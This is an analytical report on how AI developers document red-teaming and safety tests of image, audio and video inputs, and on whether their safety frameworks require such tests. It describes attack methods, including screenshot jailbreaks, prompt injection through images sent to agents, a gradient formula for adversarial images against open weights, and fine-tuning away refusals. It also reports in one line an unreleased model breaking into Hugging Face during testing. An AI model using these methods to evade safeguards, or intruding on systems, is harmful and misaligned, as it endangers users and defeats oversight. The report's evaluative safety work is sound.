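The number of attempts matters most when testers find nothing. If each attack has the same chance *p* of success, and all *n* independent attempts fail, then at 95% confidence *p* is at most about 3/*n*. That limit is 6% after 50 failed attempts and 0.06% after 5,000, and "no serious problems" could describe either result. The formula is only a rough guide, because red-teamers don't choose attacks at random.

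The answers also need to cover each kind of input. A team that spends nearly all its time testing typed prompts may find no problems with speech because it hardly tested speech inputs.

### Five accounts compared

The table compares five accounts on these questions. The Google DeepMind column covers Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Anthropic column covers only attacks on agents through screens and web pages. It combines the July 2026 card for Opus 5 with the September card for Fable 5.1, because the red-teaming details in the newer Fable 5.2 card are unconfirmed.

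| Question | GPT-4V (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-Live (2026) | Google DeepMind (2025–26) | Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who and how many? | 25 named testers | More than 100 external testers | Internal and external testers; no number | "Specialist teams"; no number | Automated attacker and professional red-teamers; number unconfirmed |
| Languages | Not given | Testers spoke 45 | "Across languages" | Not given | Unconfirmed |
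| Time, rounds or attempts | Not given | Four phases, March to June | Baseline and two more rounds | Not given | 200 attempts per computer-use scenario; 10 per browser environment |
| Inputs | Images and text | Text, audio, images and video, by phase | Speech | Not separated | Graphical interfaces, screenshots and page text |
| Model version | Early versions | Early to final versions | Before safety training, then later versions | Not given | Final version unless stated (July card) |
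| System-level safeguards | Not given | Full app in the last phase | Off | Not given | Results with and without |
| Findings | Examples in six areas; no counts | Descriptions; some led to scored tests | Priority topics; no counts | General comparison with earlier models | Attack success rates |
| Changes | More refusals | New tests and training data | Mitigations for priority topics | Findings passed to the model team | Updated browser safeguards |

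"Not given" means only that the account lacks the information. The developer may have recorded it.

### The testers

The choice of testers affects what a team can find. For GPT-4V, OpenAI recruited people with medical training, who checked the model's advice from the viewpoint of both a patient and a professional. They noticed that it could confuse left and right on a scan, where by convention the right side of the image shows the left side of the patient's body. A tester without medical training could easily have missed the error.

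GPT-4o's testers came from 29 countries, and their fields ranged from child safety to steganography (hiding messages inside other material). OpenAI reports that the testers spoke 45 languages in total, but they may not have used all of them with the model. If the team was not much larger than 100, many languages probably had only a few speakers, too few to cover a range of accents and dialects.

OpenAI describes the GPT-Live team as "internal and external red teamers across languages". This description doesn't include the number of red teamers or languages.

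At Google DeepMind, the specialist teams that check the model are separate from the team that develops it. The AI Agent Index, hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that Google also mentions "external raters" in red-teaming the Gemini app but does not name them.

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house. It also hires crowd workers through outside platforms for several tasks, including adversarial testing. The card's general description of this work does not give the number of workers or the inputs they used.

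### Inputs, versions and safeguards

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is unusually useful because it links the inputs to the version of the model:

| Phase | Testers | Inputs | Conversations | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio and text | Single exchanges | Early versions |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images and text | Single and multiple exchanges | Versions with early safety measures |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images and text | Multiple exchanges | Later versions and release candidates |
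| 4 | 65 | Audio and video | Multiple exchanges in real time | Final candidates |

The headcounts add up to 170, so some people may have taken part in more than one phase. The testers used an internal tool for the first three phases and the iPhone app for the last.

Video appears only in the fourth phase of red-teaming, when OpenAI was working with final candidates. If testers found a serious weakness in how the model handled video, OpenAI probably had little time to retrain it, but could still have added a filter or delayed the feature. External red-teaming of GPT-4o's API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products, was still under way when OpenAI published the card.

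OpenAI first red-teamed a version of GPT-Live that had no safety training, then ran two more rounds as it improved the safeguards. This is a good design because the first round provides a baseline for judging later improvements. But OpenAI does not publish the results of any round, so readers cannot make the comparison.

The GPT-Live testers worked without the system-level safeguards, so their findings don't show whether an attacker could get past the software that interrupts replies or ends calls. GPT-4o's testers used the app in the last phase of testing, but OpenAI describes no similar phase for GPT-Live, though it may have tested the safeguards separately.

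Anthropic states in the Opus 5 card that results come from the final version of the model with safeguards included, unless otherwise noted. That one sentence answers two of the eight questions. Google DeepMind could add a similar sentence to its red-teaming paragraph without revealing anything about its methods.

### What the testers found

The GPT-4V card gives the most examples. Besides the failures with hate symbols, testers found that the model gave incorrect instructions for making isotonitazene, a dangerous synthetic opioid. It misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures, but sometimes recognised poisonous mushrooms. When testers showed it several state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first.

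These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. OpenAI did not make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons a main focus of this red-teaming because it judged that image input did not meaningfully change the model's abilities in those areas. That judgement is now out of date, at least for biology, where OpenAI's virology test uses pictures.

Testers found some problems through ordinary use rather than red-teaming. In the Be My AI pilot, one blind tester reported that the model had "very confidently" described a menu item that did not exist. A similar mistake about an allergen could cause serious harm, but a red-teamer looking for forbidden content might never ask about a menu.

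GPT-4o's red-teamers got the model to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. They worried that an emotional voice would make such claims more convincing. In a separate OpenAI persuasion study with more than 3,800 participants, the model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings on people's opinions, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. These results are some evidence on the red-teamers' concern, but the study measured political preferences, so it does not show how well an emotional voice could spread a false claim.

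OpenAI also used the GPT-4o red-teaming data to design scored tests and generate training examples. It sometimes replayed the data in different voices to check that a fix still worked. When a card reports both the initial problem and the later score, as GPT-4o's does for identifying speakers, readers can see the result of the red-teaming.

The GPT-Live card's account of red-teaming is harder to assess. Early findings led OpenAI to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and the card concludes that later rounds "validated" that the mitigations were "robust". But in the card's scored test on real users' prompts, GPT-Live-1 failed 18% of the time on emotional reliance. The red-teamers may have used different prompts or a stricter definition of failure. Without their results, readers cannot tell why the two findings differ.

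Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro met its launch thresholds for child safety, but the card does not give them. Red-teamers also looked for problems outside the company's strict content policies and found "no egregious concerns". The account of Gemini 3.8 Flash, ten months later, gives almost the same findings. Neither account includes an example of even a minor failure.

### What Google DeepMind leaves out for voice models

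Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro card lists human red-teaming by specialist teams who were "deliberately trying to spot weaknesses". It also lists automated red-teaming, which tests the model at a larger scale.

The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live mentions "red teaming activities" in general terms, but its list of evaluations omits both items. The list instead includes "Human Evaluations" by specialist teams to ensure that the model follows the safety policies. These could include adversarial work, or they could just be people rating replies to ordinary prompts. The card also no longer describes the teams as being outside model development.

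The August 2026 card for Gemini 3.5 Audio has the same shorter list, though it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for more about the evaluation approach. Google DeepMind's May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash, which also accepts audio, does include the two red-teaming items, but without results.

This difference gives readers less reason to assume that anyone attacked Google DeepMind's voice models through speech. It does not show that the company did less red-teaming on them, because both voice cards introduce their lists with "included but were not limited to", and the company may have shortened a standard text.

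Finding the method for another Gemini model can also mean reading several cards. The 3.8 Flash card refers to the 3.7 Flash card for its evaluation approach, and the 3.7 Flash card refers to the 3.6 Flash card. Even if the 3.6 Flash card describes the approach in full, readers have to assume that Google DeepMind used the same one for models with different abilities.

Google DeepMind publishes much longer documents on severe risks. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has a section on how the company evaluates jailbreaks. The sections on resistance to attack cover cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. It is unconfirmed whether any of those attacks used images, audio or video.

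### Automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming can make thousands of attempts with little effort. The attacking model can attack through text just by writing, but it also needs a way to create or alter pictures and recordings to attack through images or sound. Automated red-teaming of a multimodal model may therefore still cover only typed prompts.

Google's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal Gemini team that constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways. A separate Google responsibility report (2026) adds that the company's red-teaming covers products as well as models, including agents. It is unconfirmed how much of this work uses non-text inputs.

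Anthropic's computer-use test is the clearest confirmed example of red-teaming with visual input among these developers, because the automated attacker targets an agent that works through a graphical interface. The test does not cover users who upload harmful pictures. The Opus 5 card's table of contents lists "Multimodal" under capabilities, and no heading in the chapter on harmful requests mentions images, though those sections may still include image tests.

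For GPT-4V, OpenAI converted a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether the model was easier to fool when the words appeared in an image. In a related test with screenshots of disallowed requests, the model and its refusal system together refused 100% of the requests. Both sets were fixed, so the tests do not show how the model would respond to an attacker who changed the image after each refusal.

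### Have the accounts become shorter?

OpenAI's accounts of red-teaming have become shorter. The external red-teaming section for GPT-4V takes up about seven pages, including pictures. For GPT-4o, OpenAI explained how the exercise worked in about a page and described findings elsewhere in the card. The GPT-Live account is a single paragraph of about 130 words.

The GPT-Live card's account is shorter, but it is clearer than either older card about whether the safeguards were on. The rest of the card includes scored tests based on real users' recordings. GPT-4o was also OpenAI's first model to process speech directly, so its voice risks needed more explanation. But GPT-Live introduced continuous listening, a substantial change, and its card could have given the number of testers in a few words.

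Google DeepMind's accounts of red-teaming were already short. In 2025, Fortune reported that the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston had criticized the Gemini 2.5 Pro card for its lack of detail about red-teaming. He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was holding back the results until the full release. The Gemini 3 Pro card has a paragraph of about 105 words on human red-teaming results, and the one in the 3.8 Flash card is about as long. The table has no older Anthropic account, so it does not show how that company's accounts have changed.

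### Reasons for withholding detail

OpenAI does not explain why the GPT-Live card leaves out the numbers of testers and failures. The closest Google DeepMind comes to an explanation is saying that its cards provide essential information, which the Omni Flash card also describes as "summarized". Preventing misuse, avoiding test contamination and limiting costs are all plausible reasons to withhold information, but each would justify withholding different information.

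Developers have good reason to keep a working attack private. If a certain kind of background noise reliably weakens a voice model's refusals, publishing the recording would help people misuse the model. Even a table of failures by topic could show attackers where to concentrate. The risk is lower once the developer has fixed the problem, and OpenAI's GPT-4V card shows several failures beside the launch version's improved responses. Publishing the number of testers, their languages and the hours they worked would hardly help an attacker.

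Contamination happens when a model has trained on test material or can look up the answers. A later model may then pass because it has seen the test before. Anthropic's Opus 5 card includes blocklists for two tests of the model's abilities, presumably to stop the model from finding the answers online. The risk of contamination gives developers good reason to keep prompts, pictures and recordings private, but they can publish the number of attempts and failures without revealing the test.

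A developer can also contaminate its own test by reusing training examples. This may have happened with GPT-4V. It refused every test request for unfounded guesses about people, but OpenAI had trained it on red-teaming examples of such requests, and the card does not make clear whether the test used separate ones. One sentence clarifying this would make the result easier to trust without disclosing any examples.

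Limited resources are a stronger reason to do less testing than to publish less about it. Anthropic says it may skip demanding studies for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. One such study is an uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. But a developer that has hired external testers should know how many there were and how long they worked. Counting failures takes more effort because someone has to label the conversations, though OpenAI already had a tool for reviewing and tagging conversations in the last phase of the GPT-4o exercise.

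Developers may also fear an unfair comparison. A company that runs 10,000 difficult attacks will probably find more failures than one that runs 100 easy ones, so it could look worse because it tested more carefully. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the number of attempts beside the number of failures. For GPT-Live, OpenAI could give both figures for each topic in the baseline and final rounds, and keep the recordings private.

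## What do Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Chinese developers publish?

None of these developers has a confirmed safety score for harmful requests made through an image, a recording or a video. Amazon comes closest with a test that uses pictures of 105 chemicals, but its result is unconfirmed. Meta's main safety report is more than 150 pages long, but the dozens of scores in its summary tables don't separate images, audio or video from text. Several of these companies let people download their models, which makes it easier for outsiders to test the models and to remove their safeguards.

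### Meta

Meta announced its newest main model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). The model accepts text, images, video and audio and replies in text (Pogorelec, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, 2026). Its model card covers three areas of risk: cyberattacks, misuse in chemistry and biology, and loss of human control over AI. Meta could not rule out that the model would reach the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower in all three areas.

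These categories describe harms that could involve any kind of input. A test of chemical misuse might use photographs of laboratory equipment or consist entirely of typed questions. The card also reports weaknesses in spatial understanding, which limit the model's abilities but do not show how it responds to a dangerous picture.

Meta promised that "a full report with additional safety evaluations will be available soon", but it is unconfirmed whether that report has appeared. The full report for an earlier model, Muse Spark, also came after the launch. It is dated 28 April 2026, but the model was already out by 16 April, when the University of Maryland published *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026).

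Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a "natively multimodal" model and compares it with three competitors. These are some of its results for resistance to attack, where lower scores are better:

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2 (general jailbreaks) | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Cyber Misuse (jailbreaks for cyberattacks) | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
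| FORTRESS (third-party jailbreak test) | 20.3 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 29.8 |
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Muse Spark did best of the four models on cyberattacks and worst on prompt injection, so a good result on one kind of attack did not reliably predict results on another. Likewise, a good result on one kind of input may not predict results on others.

Meta presented the agent results as a baseline for the future because most of the attacks assumed that an attacker could exploit tools the user had connected to the model, which was not possible in the Meta AI assistant at the time. That reasoning is weaker for Muse Wonder, which Meta built for agents that may handle messages, calendars and private documents. Somebody could send such an agent a picture with hidden instructions, so a result for injection through images would be more useful now than in April.

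The report lists a score of 49.7% for Muse Spark on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The standard version of the test combines questions about laboratory problems with images, but it is unconfirmed whether Meta kept the images. Either way, the score measures ability, not safety. Meta separately reports refusal rates of 98.0% and 99.4% on two sets of hazardous biology and chemistry requests. It ran those tests on the deployed system, so the rates also reflect safeguards outside the model.

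Results on ordinary harmful requests with images would naturally appear in the report's chapter on content safety, which starts on page 138, but the chapter's contents are unconfirmed. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July 2026, has a "Multimodal" section, but it is under general capabilities, as in Anthropic's Opus 5 card.

When Meta introduced these reports, it committed to explaining what it found, how it tested its models and where the tests fell short. Listing the inputs used in each test would fit that commitment and take up little space.

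Meta's older Llama 4 models, from April 2025, are a useful comparison because people could download them. Meta stated in the Llama 4 card that it had tested image understanding with up to five images at a time, and it made developers who used more images responsible for further testing. This gives developers a clear limit but does not show how often harmful image requests succeeded.

### xAI

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* describes Grok 4.6 as "primarily a text model" that accepts text and images. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a similar description. It is unconfirmed whether either card reports a safety result for images.

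People may use a model described as primarily textual mostly with text, but its image input can still be a risk. Even if only one request in a hundred includes an image, an attacker who finds that images get past the model's refusals can send one every time.

xAI has reorganised its safety tests since 2025, but it still groups them by harm or behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August of that year, has three categories: abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control. It also assesses dual-use capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation.

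This arrangement makes it easy to look up a particular harm, but a reader interested in images has to check the method of every test. xAI could keep its categories and add a column for input type. An image that asks for help with a cyberattack would then appear beside the typed version.

The main Grok cards also would not answer questions about Grok's alteration of photographs, because the altered pictures come from xAI's separate image generator, while Grok 4.6 produces text.

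### Amazon

Amazon's Nova 2 family accepts more kinds of input than Grok 4.6. Nova 2 Lite and Pro are multimodal, Nova 2 Omni accepts text, images, video and audio, and Nova 2 Sonic takes speech and replies in speech. Amazon covers the whole family in a combined technical report and model card. We have not confirmed whether the document's safety section gives separate results for these inputs.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes Amazon's most specific confirmed test. Experts collected varied images of the structures of 105 chemicals, including noisy ones, and classed each chemical as dangerous, safe or contested. They then wrote prompts for each chemical to test which requests the model would answer.

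Structural diagrams, which show a chemical's atoms and the bonds between them, are useful in this test because they let a user ask about a chemical without typing its name, and a text-only filter could miss the request. The set also includes safe chemicals, so Amazon can see whether the model refuses when it should help. OpenAI's image test for GPT-5.6 does not measure such unnecessary refusals.

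A model could still pass because it misread the picture, as it could on OpenAI's test. Amazon could check for this by first asking the model to name each chemical, then scoring safety only on the ones it recognised. Whether Amazon did this is unconfirmed.

The number of dangerous chemicals in the test also matters, because a model could get a perfect score on a few dozen pictures and still fail on a sizeable share of others. Publishing the three group sizes with the result would let readers judge this.

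Amazon does give scores for several tests of biological knowledge:

| Test | Nova 2.0 Lite | Nova Premier | Nova 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| BioLP-bench | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| VCT | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The first two tests concern laboratory procedures. Nova 2.0 Lite nearly doubled the VCT score of Nova 1.0 Pro. If Amazon kept the pictures in VCT, the newer model is much better at using laboratory images, so the missing result from the chemical test matters more.

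These results are for Lite, so they do not show how Omni responds to a spoken request or how Sonic handles a conversation. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, describes the company's wider red-teaming. Amazon uses manual, automated and third-party red-teaming in areas such as safety, security, privacy, fairness and veracity. Like xAI's categories, each of these areas could involve any type of input.

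Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also publishes service cards for customers. The card for Nova 2 Lite lists text, images and video as inputs and recommends that customers test the service on their own content for each use. This makes sense for checking accuracy, since a hospital's scans differ from a shop's product photographs. But few customers have the expertise to test whether a model recognises a nerve agent from its chemical structure, so Amazon has to do most of that testing.

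Amazon's newest main model, Ergo, has downloadable weights. Amazon (2026) introduced it on 1 December as a model for software engineering and agents, and reported extensive coding results. It is unconfirmed whether Ergo accepts images or what its model card reports about safety. If it accepts only text, a lack of image tests would not be a gap.

### Microsoft

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models but also develops its own under the name MAI. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), dated 4 September, covers a model that creates images from text and edits existing ones. The card describes the model's edits as precise and "surgical". Such an edit can change the colour of a jacket without altering the wearer's face, but the same precision could make a damaging fake of a real person more convincing.

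Microsoft's older *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* gives a better idea of its testing. According to the card, Microsoft focused its evaluation on the safeguards in its products and involved its own AI Red Team. The results are unconfirmed. The card also rates the quality of the model's pictures, and the score for portraits rose from 1095 for the first version to 1201.

The MAI-Image-2 tests may not have covered uploaded photographs. According to LabIndex's *MAI Multimodal Stack (Transcribe / Voice / Image)*, a third-party list of models, Microsoft added image editing in the next version, MAI-Image-2.5. A red team can use text prompts to try to generate a nude picture of an invented person, but testing whether someone could undress a colleague in a photograph requires a model that accepts photographs. The older results therefore can't replace tests of MAI-Image-2.6.

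Microsoft focuses on product safeguards, but LabIndex reports that in June 2026 the company began to offer MAI models through three outside services as well as its own. A filter that blocks harmful edits in a Microsoft product protects customers of another service only if that service includes the filter too. Microsoft could remove the doubt by naming the services its test results apply to.

According to LabIndex, Microsoft also has audio models, including MAI-Transcribe-1.5, which transcribes speech in 43 languages, and MAI-Voice-2, which can clone a voice in more than 15. The main danger with MAI-Voice-2 is that someone could clone a person's voice without their consent. A test of harmful spoken requests would not detect this, because the recording used to clone the voice can be harmless in itself. Microsoft would need to measure how well the system checks consent or blocks cloned voices,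 and it is unconfirmed whether the company publishes such a result.

### Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek

What Moonshot AI published about the safety of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its newest main model, is unconfirmed. The downloadable model scored 77.9% on the coding test DeepSWE in the comparison Amazon published with Ergo, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%. A model this capable should have safety documentation as thorough as that of closed models.

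More is known about its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes "native vision capabilities", and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* lists text, images and video as inputs. At launch, Moonshot AI promised a technical report with more detail on the model's architecture, training and evaluations. It is unconfirmed whether those evaluations include safety tests with images or video.

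Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, on text and images together. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists as a main finding that this joint training improves performance on both. It might also help the model refuse requests in images that it would refuse as text, but better performance does not establish that.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni accepts text, images, audio and video at the same time (Abdullahi, April 2026, *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba's Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet*). Four kinds of input can occur in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations, and testing each kind alone covers only four of them. Developers don't need a large test for all 15, but they should include some requests that are harmful only in combination, such as a spoken request that refers to something in a video.

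Alibaba advertises Qwen as "multimodal AI designed for safe use at scale" and emphasises safety, transparency and control. This general assurance to business customers does not identify which inputs Alibaba tested. The technical report for Qwen3.5-Omni may be more specific, but its safety content is unconfirmed.

Outside researchers have tested some of these models with images. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (2026) covers standard tests and adversarial attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Such tests can fill gaps in a developer's documents, but they can't show what the developer knew before release.

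In their audit, Kale and colleagues found that DeepSeek's card for Janus, a model that can interpret and generate images, reports no evaluation concerning children or explicit sexual content. They did not look for tests on violence, weapons or jailbreaks.

### What changes when people can download a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without using the developer's service.

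Outside testers benefit considerably when a developer publishes a model's weights. They can keep one version and test it repeatedly, whereas a hosted model may change between experiments. They can also try thousands of images without the developer closing their account, and other researchers can repeat the test on the same weights.

Downloadable weights also make some attacks through images much easier to find. An attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the chance of a particular harmful reply. In the simplest version, the attacker replaces the original image *x* with

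*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ log P(*y* | *x*))

Here *y* is the harmful reply the attacker wants, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces it given *x*. The gradient ∇ₓ shows which direction to move each pixel value, and ε limits the size of the change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values to adjust. If each lies between 0 and 255 and changes by no more than 8, a person may see little difference. Attackers usually repeat the step many times. Without access to the model's weights, they must estimate the effect of each change from the model's replies, and the developer may notice the unusual traffic.

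The developer also loses control of the safeguards around the model. Meta's protections against chemical and biological misuse of Muse Spark include refusals, detection of persistent misuse and monitoring of suspicious users. When someone runs a model's weights privately, only the refusals trained into the model remain, and the user can weaken those by training it further on examples of compliance.

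Losing the safeguards outside a model matters more for some harms than others. In Meta's test of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, 9.0% succeeded against Muse Spark alone and 8.2% against Meta AI, which has additional protections, so those protections made little difference. They mattered more for chemical and biological risks, where Meta relied on its mitigations to bring the model below the high-risk threshold. A card for an open model therefore needs results for the model without the developer's filters, since results that depend on those filters do not apply to copies people run themselves.

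Meta has released a smaller relative of Muse Spark for people to run themselves. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* describes a model with about 30 billion parameters (weights) that accepts text and images and runs offline on consumer hardware. Meta made it by distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. According to NVIDIA, Meta reports results for Muse Glimmer on multimodal, safety, and chemical and biological benchmarks. It is unconfirmed whether any of the safety results involve images. Muse Spark's refusal rates would be a poor guide to Muse Glimmer's, because Meta measured them on the deployed system and distillation may not preserve refusals.

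Weaknesses are also harder to fix once a model's weights are public. An external red team found a handful of jailbreaks for Muse Spark, and Meta patched most of them in Meta AI before launch. If testers find a similar weakness in weights that people have already downloaded, the developer can release a corrected version but can't make people use it. This is a strong reason to test image inputs thoroughly before publishing the weights.

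Because Kimi K3's weights are open, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) could compare Moonshot's own service with the official weights on another company's servers. Moonshot's service had a filter and used reasoning, while the other version had no such filter and had reasoning switched off, so the filter's effect is hard to isolate. The audit covered jailbreaks, refusals and dangerous knowledge, among other subjects.

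Because both the filter and the reasoning changed, auditors could not tell which one caused a difference between the versions. Reasoning alone can have a large effect, as it did in Anthropic's computer-use tests of Opus 5. Auditors could separate the effects by testing all four combinations of filter and reasoning, then repeating the tests with the same requests as images. It is unconfirmed whether Agarwal used any images.

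Google documents its open Gemma models differently from its closed models. In its 2025 card for Gemma 3, Google reports testing the model with text prompts and with prompts that included images. It ran the tests without safety filters and found "minimal policy violations" across all model sizes. The card gives no violation rate, and Google acknowledges that it used only English prompts.

The Gemini 3 Pro card gives a numerical change for image requests, but the Gemma 3 card makes clear that its result describes the model without filters, which is what people who download it will have. A card that did both would give readers a violation rate for images with the filters off. It is unconfirmed whether Google did this in the card for Gemma 4, its newer open model.

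### Published results by developer

The table covers safety tests of non-text inputs, including dangerous-capability evaluations. "Unconfirmed" means that the developer may have published a result.

| Developer and models | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Muse Spark and Muse Wonder | Unconfirmed; VCT score may involve images | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI: Grok 4.6 | Unconfirmed | Not a listed input | Not a listed input |
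| Amazon: Nova 2 | Test described; figures unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft: MAI-Image-2.6 and MAI-Voice-2 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not a listed input |
| Moonshot: Kimi K3 | Unconfirmed | Not a listed input | Unconfirmed |
| Alibaba: Qwen3.5-Omni | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek: Janus | No statement found on children or explicit content; other harms unconfirmed | Not a listed input | Not a listed input |
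| Google: Gemma 4 | Unconfirmed; described without figures for Gemma 3 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

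## Do safety frameworks and laws call for tests of non-text inputs?

Few safety frameworks and laws call for tests of non-text inputs. OpenAI's two published frameworks do not mention images, audio or video. Google's mentions modality once, and none of the three sets a danger threshold that depends on modality. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring tests of non-text inputs, but the requirement covers only severe risks and applies only to developers that signed the Code. California's law requires developers to disclose which kinds of output a model produces, but not which kinds of input it accepts.

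### The developers' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, based on what the model could do or help someone do. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. This threshold is the same whether the novice types a question or uploads a photograph.

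This is a sensible way to define a threshold, since an attack does the same damage whichever input the attacker used. But it leaves OpenAI to decide which inputs to test. OpenAI's rules on method suggest that tests should include images, because an evaluation should approximate the full capability an attacker could get from the model. Testers are supposed to use the most capable settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If photographs make a model more useful to an attacker, a text-only test does not meet that standard.

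The framework also applies to existing models when "significant new features" mean the earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Adding live speech could meet that description, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. To show that its safeguards against malicious users are sufficient, OpenAI aims to address "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. Jailbreaks through images are well known, so a safeguards report that covered only typed attacks would be incomplete by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests but may redact or summarize the results, so outsiders can't easily check this.

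The framework may already be out of date. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By then, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. It is unconfirmed whether the new version has appeared, but OpenAI still organised the GPT-6.2 card by tracked categories in November.

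None of the capability levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) mentions a type of input, such as images or audio. Critical capability levels are the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. This version added a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from automated AI research and from models that escape human control.

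Modality appears only in Google's rules for updated models. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt small, low-risk releases. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model has gained meaningful abilities that Google believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To identify such gains, Google considers "provenance, size, modality, and performance on general capability benchmarks". A version that gained live speech might therefore prompt a new assessment, but Google does not commit to one.

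Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy and Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework also based their thresholds on what a model could help people do. xAI's August 2025 framework instead set some limits as measured rates, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A model could meet that limit on a test set of only typed requests and still answer half of the same requests when they arrive as photographs. It is unconfirmed whether xAI's test set included images, or whether the current versions of these three frameworks mention modality.

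The frameworks also cover only the worst harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A fake nude picture or a reply that encourages self-harm falls far below that threshold, however often it happens. OpenAI therefore reports its image test in the Astra card's chapter on model safety, apart from the chapter on preparedness. Google DeepMind likewise puts the image row for Gemini 3.7 Flash under content safety and assesses severe risks separately. A developer whose framework ignores images may still run image tests, but it could drop them without breaking the framework.

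*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This is a particular weakness for new kinds of input, because a team that works from a fixed list of dangers has little reason to look for one that arises only when a model can listen continuously. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they predate Google's April 2026 version of its framework.

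### Dangerous-capability tests that use images

A few dangerous-capability evaluations use images. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Meta and Amazon report results for. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. For example, a test-taker might see a photograph of infected cells after a failed experiment and have to explain what went wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

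Pictures matter here because much practical laboratory knowledge is hard to put into words. An expert may be able to tell by looking at a culture that something is wrong, but a novice may not know which details to describe. If a model can interpret a photograph of the culture, the novice doesn't have to describe it.

LAB-Bench covers a wider range of biology skills. One part, FigQA, consists of questions about figures from research papers, shown without their captions. Other parts use only text, including Cloning Scenarios, which is about planning work with DNA. A developer can therefore report a LAB-Bench score without having tested the model on images.

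Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers both tests. The model improved significantly on LAB-Bench, especially on Cloning Scenarios, but showed no statistically significant change on VCT. Google shuffled the answer choices and repeated the questions to reduce the effect of chance. It is unconfirmed whether the model received the images.

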